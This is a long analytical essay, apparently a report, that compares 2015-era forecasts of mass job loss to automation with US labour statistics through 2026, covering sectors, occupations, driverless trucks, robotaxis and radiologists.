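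Average unemployment across the OECD fell from 6.8 percent in 2015 to 5.4 percent in 2019. It jumped to nearly 9 percent in April 2020, was below 5 percent in 2023, and was about 5 percent in late 2025. The 2015 figure was still high because southern Europe had not recovered from its debt crisis, so the later improvement looks better than it would from a normal starting year. The same is true, to a smaller degree, of the United States.

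### The indicators that Thompson chose

Low unemployment would not have surprised Derek Thompson, whose Atlantic essay was the most careful of the gloomy forecasts. In *A World Without Work* he noted that unemployment was just over 5 percent and that 2014 had been the century's best year for job growth. He worried about slower changes. Brookings' *the end of laboring days* lists two of them, workers' shrinking share of national income and the decline in prime-age men working. Thompson also pointed to the poor jobs and pay of recent graduates, and thought the next couple of recessions would be more revealing, since employers tend to make their deepest cuts in a downturn.

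Prime-age employment clearly went against Thompson's forecast. When he wrote, the share of prime-age Americans in work had partly recovered from the last recession but was still well below its level in 2000. It then rose by another 3.5 percentage points. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018) describes a much older decline among prime-age men, whose share working or looking for work fell from about 97 percent in the 1950s to about 88 percent. When WBUR (2016) interviewed Thompson, roughly one prime-age man in six had no job. By 2023 it was closer to one in seven. The long decline among men had stopped, but most of the drop since the 1950s has not been reversed.

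Thompson's forecast was about full-time jobs. About 83 percent of employed Americans worked full-time in October 2026, compared with about 82 percent in 2015, so a shift to part-time work did not hide a loss of full-time jobs.

The employment rate for all adults barely rose, from 59.0 percent of people aged 15 and over in 2015 to 59.1 percent in 2025, according to FRED's *Employment to Population Ratio for the United States*. Ageing explains why it improved less than the rate for people aged 25 to 54. In October 2026, 81 percent of that prime-age group had a job, compared with only about 40 percent of all other adults. Each percentage point of the adult population that moves from the first group to the second therefore lowers the overall rate by about 0.4 points, even if employment rates at each age stay the same. The prime-age group shrank from about 50 to 47 percent of adults over the period,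 which lowered the overall rate by roughly 1 point.

Ageing also matters for Moshe Vardi's forecast, because it covered adults of all ages. About 41 percent of American adults had no job in October 2026, the same share as when he spoke in 2016.

The next recession came in 2020. Payrolls fell from 150.9 million in March to 130.4 million in April, according to FRED's *All Employees, Total Nonfarm (PAYEMS)*. By July 2022, employers had restored all the lost jobs and unemployment was back at 3.5 percent, according to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2022). The recovery took less than two and a half years, whereas payrolls took more than six years to pass their old peak after the recession of 2007–09.

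The employment rate for all adults was still 1.2 percentage points lower in July 2022 than before the pandemic. But the rate for prime-age adults (25 to 54) averaged 79.9 percent that year, almost the same as in 2019, so older people accounted for most of the decline.

I would not call this a clean test, though, and neither should a defender of either side.

 

Thompson specified a couple of downturns, but there has been only one, the 2020 recession, and it was strange. Governments closed businesses to slow a disease, most of the early layoffs were temporary, and Congress spent trillions of dollars to support households and firms. Employers had little reason to redesign jobs that they expected to refill within weeks. But the risk of infection gave restaurants, shops and warehouses an unusually strong reason to replace people with machines, and many of these employers were soon competing for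 staff.

**Labour's share of income.** This fell, as he predicted. On the BLS measure for businesses outside farming, workers received about 54 percent of output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Automation would lower the share if machines took over work and their owners kept the savings. So would weaker competition between firms, which lets them raise prices without raising pay, or a period in which prices rise faster than wages. By Rainey's figures, prices rose 3.7 percent in the year to November 2026, while hourly pay rose 3.0 percent. But between 2015 and October 2026, average hourly earnings rose by about half, to $38.00, while prices rose by roughly 40 percent.

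**Recent graduates.** The evidence on Thompson's account of graduates is mixed, and it contradicted him more clearly in 2019 than in 2025. He wrote that their real wages had fallen by 7.7 percent since 2000, and that more of them than in 2007 held jobs that had not traditionally required a degree. Their real wages have since risen. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree at about 42 percent in late 2025, a little lower than in the mid-2010s but the highest since 2020. Recent graduates' unemployment rate had also risen above that of workers in general.

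### Losses that totals can hide

Total employment can rise even as machines displace many workers by taking over their tasks. American employers hire roughly 5 million people in a typical month, and nearly as many leave their jobs. The monthly change in payrolls is the small difference between these two flows, so many thousands of people could lose their jobs to machines each month without any visible effect on the total.

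The change in jobs over a period has three parts:

change in jobs = growth from other causes − jobs displaced + jobs that automation creates

Official statistics measure only the left side, the net change in employment, which was about +17 million between 2015 and 2026. That total could be 17 − 0 + 0, if automation had no effect, or 22 − 8 + 3, if it displaced 8 million jobs. Choosing between them requires knowing what employment would have been without automation, which cannot be determined from the totals.

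The totals do limit how many jobs machines could have eliminated. If machines had removed 47 percent of the 142 million jobs of 2015, or about 67 million, the economy would have needed 84 million new jobs in eleven years for payrolls to still grow by 17 million. That is more than half as many jobs as existed at the start, and nobody has found growth on that scale. The totals are consistent, however, with the displacement of a few million jobs.

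Growth from government borrowing could also have offset such a loss. The federal deficit was about 6 percent of national income in 2023 and 2024, very high for years of low unemployment, and the spending supported jobs that might not otherwise have existed. Investment in AI now supports jobs too. Rainey credits it with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026, so some of the employment in the totals currently comes from AI itself.

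### Productivity as a second test

Productivity, the output per hour of work, can show displacement that employment totals don't. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, and machines take over the work of 20 of them. If those 20 stay unemployed, 80 workers produce 100 units, and output per worker rises by 25 percent. If all 20 find equally productive jobs, employment doesn't change, but 100 workers now produce 120 units, so output per worker still rises by 20 percent.

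Fast replacement of workers should therefore have shown up as fast productivity growth. Dean Baker calculated that automating 47 percent of jobs over 20 years would mean productivity growth of more than 3 percent a year. Between 2010 and 2019, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by only a little over 1 percent a year, one of the slowest stretches since the Second World War.

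Productivity growth then picked up to about 2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and late 2025. Some of the early rise occurred because restaurants and hotels laid off millions of people in 2020 whose measured output per hour was low, which raised the average without making the remaining workers more productive. Productivity fell in 2022, then grew more strongly over the next three years. Economists have attributed the growth to remote work, new businesses, a tight labour market that moved people into better jobs, and AI, but they have not agreed on how much each contributed.

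The test has weaknesses. If the 20 displaced workers find jobs in which they produce half as much, total output is 110 units and productivity rises by only 10 percent, which hides part of the displacement. Slow progress in the rest of the economy could hide more. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, has also argued that a major new technology can hold down measured productivity at first, because firms spend years reorganising and training staff. On that view, slow productivity growth in the 2010s shows that machines had not yet replaced many workers, but it cannot be used to predict the 2020s.

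Brynjolfsson has a bet on this with Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, who thinks digital technology matters less for growth than electricity or the combustion engine did. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in American businesses outside farming grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from 2020 through 2029. The $400 stake goes to charity. Brynjolfsson was narrowly ahead on the figures to late 2025.

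A win for Brynjolfsson would not show that the forecasts of mass unemployment were right. Growth of 1.8 percent a year raises output per hour by about 20 percent in a decade, while Baker's rate would raise it by 37 percent. Between 1995 and 2005, productivity grew almost that fast, and American unemployment stayed between about 4 and 6 percent.

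## Which sectors and occupations grew and which shrank

Most of the jobs American employers added after 2015 were in health care, business services, construction and the delivery of goods. No large sector lost more than about 1 percent of its jobs. Manufacturing employment grew slightly, although the Telegraph had expected robots to take over the sector on a huge scale. Individual occupations varied much more than sectors did. There were more accountants and truck drivers than in 2015, but fewer shop assistants, cashiers and office clerks, and less than half as many telemarketers.

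### Sectors

The latest figures below come from the October 2026 BLS jobs release. The 2015 figures are annual averages from the same employer survey.

| Sector | 2015 (millions) | October 2026 (millions) | Change (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 18.6 | 24.0 | +5.4 | +29% |
| Professional and business services | 19.7 | 22.6 | +2.9 | +15% |
| Construction | 6.5 | 8.4 | +1.9 | +30% |
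| Transport and warehousing | 4.9 | 6.6 | +1.8 | +37% |
| Leisure and hospitality | 15.2 | about 17 | about +1.8 | about +12% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 8.1 | 9.1 | +1.0 | +12% |
| Manufacturing | 12.3 | 12.7 | +0.3 | +3% |
| Information | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | about 0% |
| Retail | 15.6 | 15.5 | −0.1 | −1% |
| All sectors, including those not listed | 141.8 | 159.3 | +17.5 | +12% |

Health care and social assistance had about 13 percent of all jobs in 2015 but supplied nearly a third of the increase. The main cause is probably an ageing population. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2022 to 2032, people aged 65 and over were 17 percent of the population in 2019 but accounted for 35 percent of health spending. The Bureau expects their number to rise from 57 million to 71 million over the decade. Employers would have needed most of the additional nurses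 and carers regardless of automation elsewhere. Employment outside the sector still grew by about 10 percent.

The figures for retail and transport partly reflect the shift to online shopping. When people order online, warehouse workers and delivery drivers do some of the work that shop assistants used to do. Warehouses and courier firms now have 2.9 million of the 6.6 million jobs in transport and warehousing, about twice as many as trucking firms. When a shop closes because its customers have moved online, technology has caused the job losses, but not through robots doing the shop assistants' work.

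Two office-based sectors shrank in the year to October 2026. Information, which covers publishing, film, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, lost 119,000 jobs, or 4 percent. Finance lost 99,000, nearly all at insurers. Language models can do much of the work in both sectors, so AI may be part of the reason. But the largest loss within information was 35,000 jobs in telecommunications, where employment had been falling for two decades, and film studios lost another 20,000. The job counts can't separate any effect of AI from these older declines.

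### Robots and 45 percent of factory jobs

The Telegraph forecast that robots would take over 45 percent of manufacturing jobs by November 2025. A loss of that size would have left the United States with about 6.8 million factory jobs. In October 2025 it had 12.6 million, 2 percent more than in 2015.

Growth in output can hide job displacement in the national totals, but it could have hidden little in manufacturing. American factories produced roughly as much in 2025 as in 2015, by the Federal Reserve's index. If robots had taken over 45 percent of the work while output stayed the same, employment would have fallen by about that much, unless the remaining workers had become far less productive. Manufacturing employment is therefore a better test of this forecast than total employment is of the broader ones.

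The forecast was also wrong for the world as a whole. Manufacturing accounted for about 14 percent of world employment in both 2015 and 2022, according to United Nations figures, and total employment grew in between. In 2015 that was roughly 450 million workers, so the forecast would have required robots to take about 200 million jobs. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, about 3 million more than in 2015. Each additional robot would have had to replace more than 60 people. The employment figures are rough, since many poor countries rarely survey their workers, but no plausible error in them is large enough to make the forecast correct.

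Forecasts of mass unemployment were easier to believe in 2015 because American factories had recently lost so many workers. Manufacturing employment fell by a third, from 17.3 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in 2010. Machines contributed to that decline, along with Chinese imports and two recessions, and it ended when the economy recovered.

Employment in production occupations, which include assemblers, machinists and welders, fell by about 4 percent between May 2015 and May 2024, from 9.1 million to the 8.7 million reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Summary* (2025). These occupations can shrink while the manufacturing sector grows, because manufacturers also employ engineers, managers and sales staff, and some production workers, such as supermarket bakers and laundry workers, work outside the sector.

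### The occupations that the articles named

Counts of occupations come from a different survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS). It covers about 1.1 million workplaces and combines six rounds of answers collected over three years (Bureau of Labor Statistics [BLS], *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). The figures for May 2025 therefore include some answers from November 2022, and a sudden change takes years to show up fully. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, which matters a lot in some occupations. It counted 888,000 maids and housekeeping cleaners in 2009, while a BLS series that includes the self-employed counted 1.5 million in 2008.

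The estimation method also changed between 2015 and 2025. For 2015, statisticians weighted the sampled workplaces to represent all the others, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2015 OES Estimates*. For 2025, they used a model that estimates the data for each missing workplace from about ten similar ones. Small differences between the two years may reflect this change rather than the labour market.

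Derek Thompson's Atlantic essay described retail salespersons, cashiers, food and beverage servers, and office clerks as highly susceptible to automation, according to the Oxford scores. These were four of the most common American occupations, with 15.4 million workers in total. David Ignatius's Washington Post column named truck drivers, accountants, factory workers and clerks. The 2015 figures below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2015 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and later tables of the same release. The latest figures are for May 2024 or May 2025.

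| Occupation | Named by | May 2015 (millions) | Latest (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salespersons | Thompson | 4.61 | 3.9 (2025) | about −15% |
| Cashiers | Thompson | 3.48 | about 3.1 (2024) | about −10% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | Thompson, as part of food and beverage servers | 3.70 | 3.9 (2025) | about +5% |
| General office clerks | Thompson and Ignatius | 2.94 | about 2.5 (2024) | about −15% |
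| Heavy truck drivers | Ignatius | 1.68 | about 2.1 (2024) | about +23% |
| Accountants and auditors | Ignatius | 1.23 | 1.45 (2025) | +18% |
| Production occupations | Ignatius, as factory workers | 9.1 | 8.7 (2024) | about −4% |
| All occupations | | 137.9 | 155.5 (2025) | +13% |

The survey divides food and beverage servers among several occupations. The table includes only the largest of these, so Thompson's four occupations total 14.7 million here instead of 15.4 million. The latest total is about 13.4 million, a fall of 9 percent in a decade when total employment grew by 13 percent. If these jobs had kept pace with total employment, there would be about 3 million more of them.

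This substantial shortfall supports the gloomy articles more than any of the sector figures do. Thompson had picked jobs that were about to decline. But the falls were gradual, 10 to 15 percent over about ten years, and the counts don't show what caused them. Online shopping and the pandemic would both have reduced the number of shop salespeople even without new machines in shops.

Employment in the four groups on Ignatius's list held up better, slipping from about 14.9 million in 2015 to about 14.7 million in the latest counts, because gains among drivers and accountants nearly made up for losses among clerks and factory workers. Ignatius wrote of tens of millions of these jobs disappearing, but by these definitions fewer than 15 million people held them in 2015.

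The forecasts were most clearly wrong about accountants, who had an Oxford score of 0.94 but whose number grew faster than total employment. Even the number of tax preparers, whose work is more exposed to software than most accounting, did not decline in the survey, which found 72,000 in 2015 and 76,000 in 2025.

General office clerks fit the forecasts more closely. They file, type, answer telephones and enter data, and their number fell by about 400,000. The title is a catch-all, however, so the count also falls when an employer gives a clerk a more specialised title.

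The country's largest occupation is now home health and personal care aides, who help old and disabled people with washing, dressing and meals. Employers employed 2.2 million of them in 2015 and 4.3 million in 2025, more than the number of retail salespersons.

### Occupations in steep decline

A few occupations shrank as fast as the articles suggested, but most of the decline came before the articles appeared. The 1999 and 2018 figures below are from *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, a 2022 study by Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

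| Occupation | 1999 | May 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 520,000 | 199,000 | 175,000 |
| Telemarketers | 486,000 | 227,000 | 164,000 |
| Word processors and typists | 271,000 | 69,000 | 53,000 |
| File clerks | 267,000 | 141,000 | 110,000 |
| Switchboard operators | 249,000 | 101,000 | 72,000 |

These five occupations lost about 1.2 million jobs between 1999 and 2018, 87 percent of them by May 2015. Average annual losses then fell from about 66,000 jobs to about 54,000, but the rate of decline rose from about 5 percent a year to about 8 percent because so few of the jobs were left. The faster rate may not mean much, since the survey averages over three years and the period after May 2015 is only three years long.

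Handel attributes the loss of typing and data entry jobs to the spread of personal computers from the early 1980s and the later growth of digital data capture. Both are automation, but neither depends on robots or machine learning. BLS researchers, by contrast, blamed the decline in telemarketing jobs mostly on "do not call" registries and caller ID, which let people avoid the calls whether a person or a machine was making them. By 2023 there were fewer than 100,000 telemarketers.

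In 2015 the five occupations together accounted for 0.5 percent of American employees, so even losing all of these jobs would barely have changed the national figures.

### Programmers who became developers

Employment of computer programmers changed most dramatically, falling 68 percent, from 289,420 in May 2015 to 92,230 in May 2025. But the figures for software developers weaken the case that machines had taken over most programming.

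| | May 2015 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 289,420 | 92,230 | −68% |
| Software developers | 1,138,480 | 1,687,890 | +48% |
| Both | 1,427,900 | 1,780,120 | +25% |

In the official classification, programmers mainly write code to a design that somebody else supplies, while developers also design the software. Many people do some of each. If a company gives its programmers wider duties or just a new title, they can be counted as developers instead, and the number of programmers falls without anyone losing a job. The counts don't show how much of the 197,000 drop in programmers came from such changes. Some of the work also went abroad, which BLS researchers considered the main reason for the decline they projected after 2019.

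Revisions to the classification can also make growth look larger than it was. The wider group that contains programmers, developers and web developers grew by 26 percent between 2015 and 2025, excluding software testers. Including the 187,000 testers raises the figure to 38 percent, but the survey counted them elsewhere until a revision in 2018 added them to the group.

The same revision produced a false decline in office work. In 2015 the office and administrative group had 21.8 million employees, including 1.9 million stock clerks and order fillers, many of whom work in shops and warehouses. The revised classification groups them with transport workers. Comparing the office group before and after the change would therefore show a drop of nearly 9 percent, even though these jobs had only been reclassified.

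The number of truck drivers depends on which occupational code is used. Handel notes that some estimates of the jobs at risk from self-driving trucks use a broad code with 3 million workers, including people who deliver and sell goods along a local route. The narrower code for heavy trucks had 1.7 million, including some who drove cement mixers. Comparing the broad figure from a 2015 article with today's count of heavy truck drivers would suggest that a third of the jobs had gone, but the number of heavy truck drivers has risen.

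The newest counts are also too early to measure much of the current generation of AI's effect on jobs. They end in May 2025 and include survey answers from two and a half years earlier, so they would mostly miss any programming jobs lost since coding agents became good.

### Handel's 27 occupations

Telemarketers and accountants support opposite sides of the argument, and a writer can always find more examples of either kind. Handel's study reduces this problem by using the pessimists' own examples. He collected the occupations that widely cited works on automation had said robots and AI were taking or soon would take, then looked up what had happened to them.

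Twenty-seven of the occupations said to be at risk, from surgeons and translators to cashiers and farmworkers, can be followed in Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data. Together they had 31.2 million jobs in 2008 and 33.5 million in 2019, counting the self-employed. Their share of all jobs hardly changed, going from 20.7 to 20.6 percent. BLS projected that they would have 34.1 million jobs in 2029.

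Handel then tried to separate the effects of new technology from those of old. Earlier computers had largely left ten of the occupations untouched, including truck drivers, janitors, translators and fast-food workers, so a decline among them would point more clearly to robots and AI. Together, these ten grew from 13.3 million jobs in 2008 to 15.1 million in 2019, faster than employment as a whole. Only surgeons declined markedly, and Handel thought robots were probably not the reason. Office software, the internet or offshoring had already affected the other 17, including programmers, telemarketers, journalists and travel ticket agents. Together, these grew only from 17.9 to 18.4 million jobs, and 11 of them shrank between 2008 and 2018. The number of programmers fell by 41 percent in that decade, and the number of telemarketers by 51 percent.

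Some of the cases show that the existence of a working machine is a poor predictor of employment. Companies have sold robot vacuum cleaners since 2002, and vacuuming is much of a cleaner's work, yet the number of maids and housekeeping cleaners fell by only 0.3 percent between 2008 and 2018. In 2012 a San Francisco startup demonstrated a machine said to make 350 hamburgers an hour, and some writers thought fast-food employment could fall by 25 to 50 percent by about 2030. Fast-food employment rose by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. One author wrote that tax software did the jobs of hundreds of thousands of tax preparers, but by Handel's figures the occupation had never employed as many as 100,000 people.

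Handel also worked out how unusual a loss of about 47 percent would be. An occupation that shrinks by 25 percent in each of two decades loses about 44 percent of its jobs (1 − 0.75 × 0.75). Of the 669 occupations he could follow from 1999 to 2018, only 15 percent shrank that fast. They had 9 percent of all jobs in 1999, because steep declines were more common in small occupations. About half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10 percent a decade.

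The national totals hide losses in some occupations. Occupations that shrank by more than 5 percent between 1999 and 2018 lost 8.5 million jobs, or 7.4 percent of all jobs in 1999, while the remaining occupations gained 28 million. The 8.5 million includes jobs lost to imports and offshoring, so it overstates how many jobs machines replaced in those occupations. It also leaves out people whom machines replaced in occupations that were growing.

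Handel treats the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses, so his benchmark tests the press version of the number, not the Oxford estimate of exposure. The historical comparison shows that the pessimists' forecast required a break with history, but it can't rule out the break they were predicting.

I find his confidence in the projections for 2029 harder to share.

BLS had projected that the whole group would grow by 7.8 percent between 2008 and 2018, and it grew by 7.5 percent. The figures were close because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. BLS expected programmers to decline by 3 percent and telemarketers by 11 percent, but both fell far more. It expected ticket agents to grow by 8 percent, but they shrank by 21 percent. It projected a slight fall in the number of labourers who move freight and stock by hand, but their number rose by 27 percent as online shopping spread.

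The later projections have already missed for some of the same occupations. BLS expected 194,000 programmers in 2029, but employers had fewer than half that many in 2025. It also expected 4.3 million retail salespersons in 2029, almost as many as in 2019, but the 2025 count was 3.9 million. Few people in either occupation are self-employed, so the difference between the surveys explains little of these gaps.

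Among Handel's other occupations, OEWS counts show that personal financial advisers grew by 35 percent between May 2015 and May 2025, despite software that gives investment advice, and lawyers grew by 24 percent. Maids and housekeeping cleaners fell by 7 percent, and loan officers fell by 10 percent, from 304,000 to 274,000. Software now handles much of a loan application, but mortgage rates also more than doubled in 2022, and far fewer people applied.

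## Truck drivers, radiologists, cashiers and bank tellers since 2015

Forecasters in 2016 predicted that AI would soon replace truck drivers and radiologists, but the United States now has more of both. It has fewer cashiers and bank tellers, mainly because customers scan their own shopping, order online and bank by phone. AI played at most a small part in those two declines.

The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' OEWS figures for May 2015 with those for May 2025. Radiologists have no 2015 figure because the classification used at the time grouped them with other physicians.

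| Occupation | Jobs, 2015 | Jobs, 2025 | Change | Median hourly pay, 2015 | Median hourly pay, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 2,062,040 | +23% | $19.36 | $28.19 | +46% |
| Radiologists | no count | 26,770 | | no figure | $202.34 | |
| Cashiers | 3,478,420 | 3,089,410 | −11% | $9.28 | $15.81 | +70% |
| Bank tellers | 498,460 | 329,480 | −34% | $12.70 | $20.69 | +63% |
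| All occupations | 137.9 million | 155.5 million | +13% | $17.40 | $24.51 | +41% |

Consumer prices rose by about 35 percent over the same decade.

### The White House range for driving jobs

In August 2016, Tech.co's *Why Self-Driving Vehicles Will Massively Dent the U.S. Economy* predicted that large shipping companies would be the first to switch to driverless vehicles because they stood to save so much. The most widely quoted numbers came four months later, when the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* that self-driving vehicles might threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million existing American jobs.

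The economists started from the May 2015 counts for five driving occupations and added about 364,000 self-employed drivers for ride-hailing services such as Uber. They then multiplied each count by the share of jobs they considered threatened.

| Drivers | Jobs, 2015 | Share threatened | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 1,678,280 | 80–100% | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
| Light trucks and delivery vans | 826,510 | 20–60% | 165,300–495,910 |
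| School and special-client buses | 505,560 | 30–40% | 151,670–202,220 |
| Ride-hailing, self-employed | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxis and chauffeured cars | 180,960 | 60–100% | 108,580–180,960 |
| City and intercity buses | 168,620 | 60–100% | 101,170–168,620 |
| Total | 3,723,930 | 59–83% | 2,196,940–3,089,990 |

The shares were judgements, based on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of existing and planned technology. School bus drivers got a low share because they also look after children, and somebody would still have to do that on a driverless bus. The economists cautioned that they had not subtracted any new jobs the technology might create, and that the changes might take years or decades.

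Several publications repeated the numbers without the caveats. New Equipment Digest reported only the top of the range, writing that autonomous vehicles could replace nearly 3.1 million drivers. Supply Chain Dive said 80 to 100 percent of heavy-truck drivers' jobs were at risk of loss, although the economists had included jobs that would only change. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, added a time frame to the estimate, writing that self-driving vehicles would replace 2 to 3 million drivers over the next 15 years. A later table from the Economic Policy Institute listed the White House numbers under a heading about a Goldman Sachs forecast and credited them to Ed Wytkind.

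Articles also disagreed about how many truck drivers there were. Some counted only the 1.7 million who drove heavy trucks, while others used the broader official category of about 3 million, which in May 2015 also included 827,000 drivers of light trucks and vans and 418,000 "driver/sales workers". These are quite different jobs. Nearly two-thirds of heavy-truck jobs require previous experience, compared with 27 percent of light-truck jobs and 16 percent of driver/sales jobs, according to *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line about a study by two government economists, Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco.

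The White House's upper figure of 3.1 million is close to the broad count of truck drivers only by coincidence, because it excludes driver/sales workers and many delivery drivers but includes bus and taxi drivers. The Commerce Department used a much broader definition and counted 15.5 million workers in occupations that automated vehicles could affect to some degree. Most of these workers drive only as part of another job.

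By 2025 employment had grown in most of the groups that the White House economists considered threatened. Jobs in their five occupations of employed drivers rose 16 percent, from 3.36 million in 2015 to 3.90 million in 2025. Nearly all of the growth was in jobs driving trucks and vans. The number of employees driving buses, taxis and chauffeured cars stayed at about 850,000.

### Driverless trucks in 2026

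The simplest reason truck drivers kept their jobs is that hardly any driverless trucks were on the road. In October 2016 a truck from Otto, a startup that Uber had just bought, carried beer about 120 miles along a Colorado motorway while its driver sat in the sleeping berth. A commercial service seemed perhaps a few years away, but Uber closed its truck programme in 2018, the startup Starsky Robotics shut down in 2020, and Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped developing trucks in 2023. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, calls the sector in the early 2020s a graveyard of failed startups and research projects.

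Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in 2025. By June 2026 its trucks had covered 440,000 miles, according to Paxton. A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so this was less than five years' work for one person.

Aurora now plans to grow quickly. In July 2026 it introduced a second generation of trucks, with cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). Roush, the firm that fits the equipment, was aiming to produce trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, 2026, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*). Aurora's target is 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of the year, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026, *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿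 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光*). The haulage firm Hirschbach intends to add 500 in 2027 and 2028, but under a memorandum of understanding, which is usually weaker than a firm order.

Even if Aurora meets its target, 200 trucks would replace few drivers. American drivers may spend no more than 11 hours at the wheel between rest periods, while a driverless truck can keep going. If each truck did the work of three people, the 200 would replace 600 drivers, or 0.03 percent of the 2.06 million. Other companies add to the total. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had started a service in Texas. California issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks only in August 2026, to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported that the Teamsters, the main union for truck drivers, had sued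 a few days earlier to overturn the state's new rules.

The economic case for replacing drivers is strong if driverless trucks work. From 2027, Aurora wants to move customers to a subscription under which they own the truck and pay at least 85 cents a mile for the driving system. Drivers' pay and benefits cost American haulage firms about a dollar a mile, and a truck that runs day and night also earns more. Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026.

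Robotaxis are much further along. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Human drivers completing two rides an hour over an eight-hour shift would need about 3,200 people to match that daily total. A safety recall in December 2025 covered about 3,000 Waymo cars, which gives an idea of the fleet's size then, and the company has expanded since. Most of the human drivers who compete with robotaxis work for themselves through Uber and Lyft. OEWS doesn't count them, so its figures could miss the first substantial job losses from self-driving vehicles.

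### What truck drivers do besides driving on motorways

Driverless trucks handle the motorway part of a journey best. Drivers also inspect the trailer, tie down the load, keep records and deal with breakdowns, and some load and unload the truck. More than 80 percent of tractor-trailer jobs require medium or heavy physical strength, according to Land Line. Sensors can detect a soft tyre or a shifting load, but a person still has to fix the problem. Some developers therefore planned to have people drive the first and last miles and software drive the rest. Gittleman and Monaco based their analysis partly on the plans of Starsky and Waymo, both of which later gave up on trucks.

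How many jobs this plan threatens depends on how many truckers mainly drive long distances, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own publications conflict on this point. Gittleman and Monaco describe long-haul work as a minority of trucking jobs, but the bureau's careers guide *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* describes most tractor-trailer drivers as long-haul. They may differ partly because there is no agreed distance at which long-haul begins. According to the bureau, only 900,880 of the 2.06 million heavy-truck drivers worked for trucking firms in 2025. The lower estimate is more believable because many of the others work for wholesalers, manufacturers and builders, whose deliveries are often local.

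Even a fairly fast switch to self-driving trucks might not cause mass layoffs. Seger's *Will autonomous vehicles take truck drivers' jobs?* cites a Department of Transportation study in which fast adoption removes 1.7 percent of long-haul jobs a year. The careers guide projects about 237,600 openings for heavy-truck drivers each year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. That is more than 10 percent of all heavy-truck driving jobs, so employers could cut 1.7 percent a year by hiring fewer people. This would still hurt people who had hoped to become drivers. Seger also cites a gloomier estimate of 1 to 2 million driving jobs lost between 2035 and 2045.

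The growth in truck driving since 2015 therefore doesn't show that drivers can withstand competition from driverless trucks, because they have hardly faced any.

### Radiologists

For most of the decade, radiologists have worked with the technology that was supposed to replace them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His advice also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once the software was better.

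The prediction about software was reasonable. Neural networks had recently overtaken older methods at recognising objects in photographs, and in late 2016 Google researchers reported that a network could detect diabetic eye disease about as well as eye doctors. A year later a Stanford group reported that its network beat four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. But each of the two medical systems looked for one disease, while a radiologist reading a chest scan has to notice anything that might be wrong.

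Most of the software that hospitals have bought since then is also narrow. By late 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. A typical product looks for signs of a stroke, a blood clot in the lung or a broken bone, and marks the place on the image or moves the patient up the queue. A radiologist still reads the scan and signs the report, though in 2022 European regulators approved a program that reports on some normal chest X-rays by itself.

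The best evidence that such software can save work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, software rated the risk of each image, and only the riskiest images went to two radiologists. Radiologists did 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers than with the usual method. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so a hospital could get the same reduction only by letting software read some mammograms alone.

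General-purpose AI models have improved rapidly at reading difficult scans. On Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 50 such scans published in September 2025, qualified radiologists got 83 percent right, trainees 45 percent and the best AI model 30 percent. Two months later Google's newest model got 51 percent, more than the trainees. Models have advanced a great deal since, so these scores are a poor guide to what they can do at the end of 2026. They do show that Hinton's five-year forecast was too early for difficult images, since the best general-purpose model was still well behind the specialists nine years after he made it.

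Reading images is also only part of the job. Researchers followed radiologists at three Canadian hospitals in 2012 and found that the doctors spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors, supervising scans, teaching and performing procedures. Software that halved the reading time would have freed 18 percent of the working day, which a hospital with a backlog could fill with more scans.

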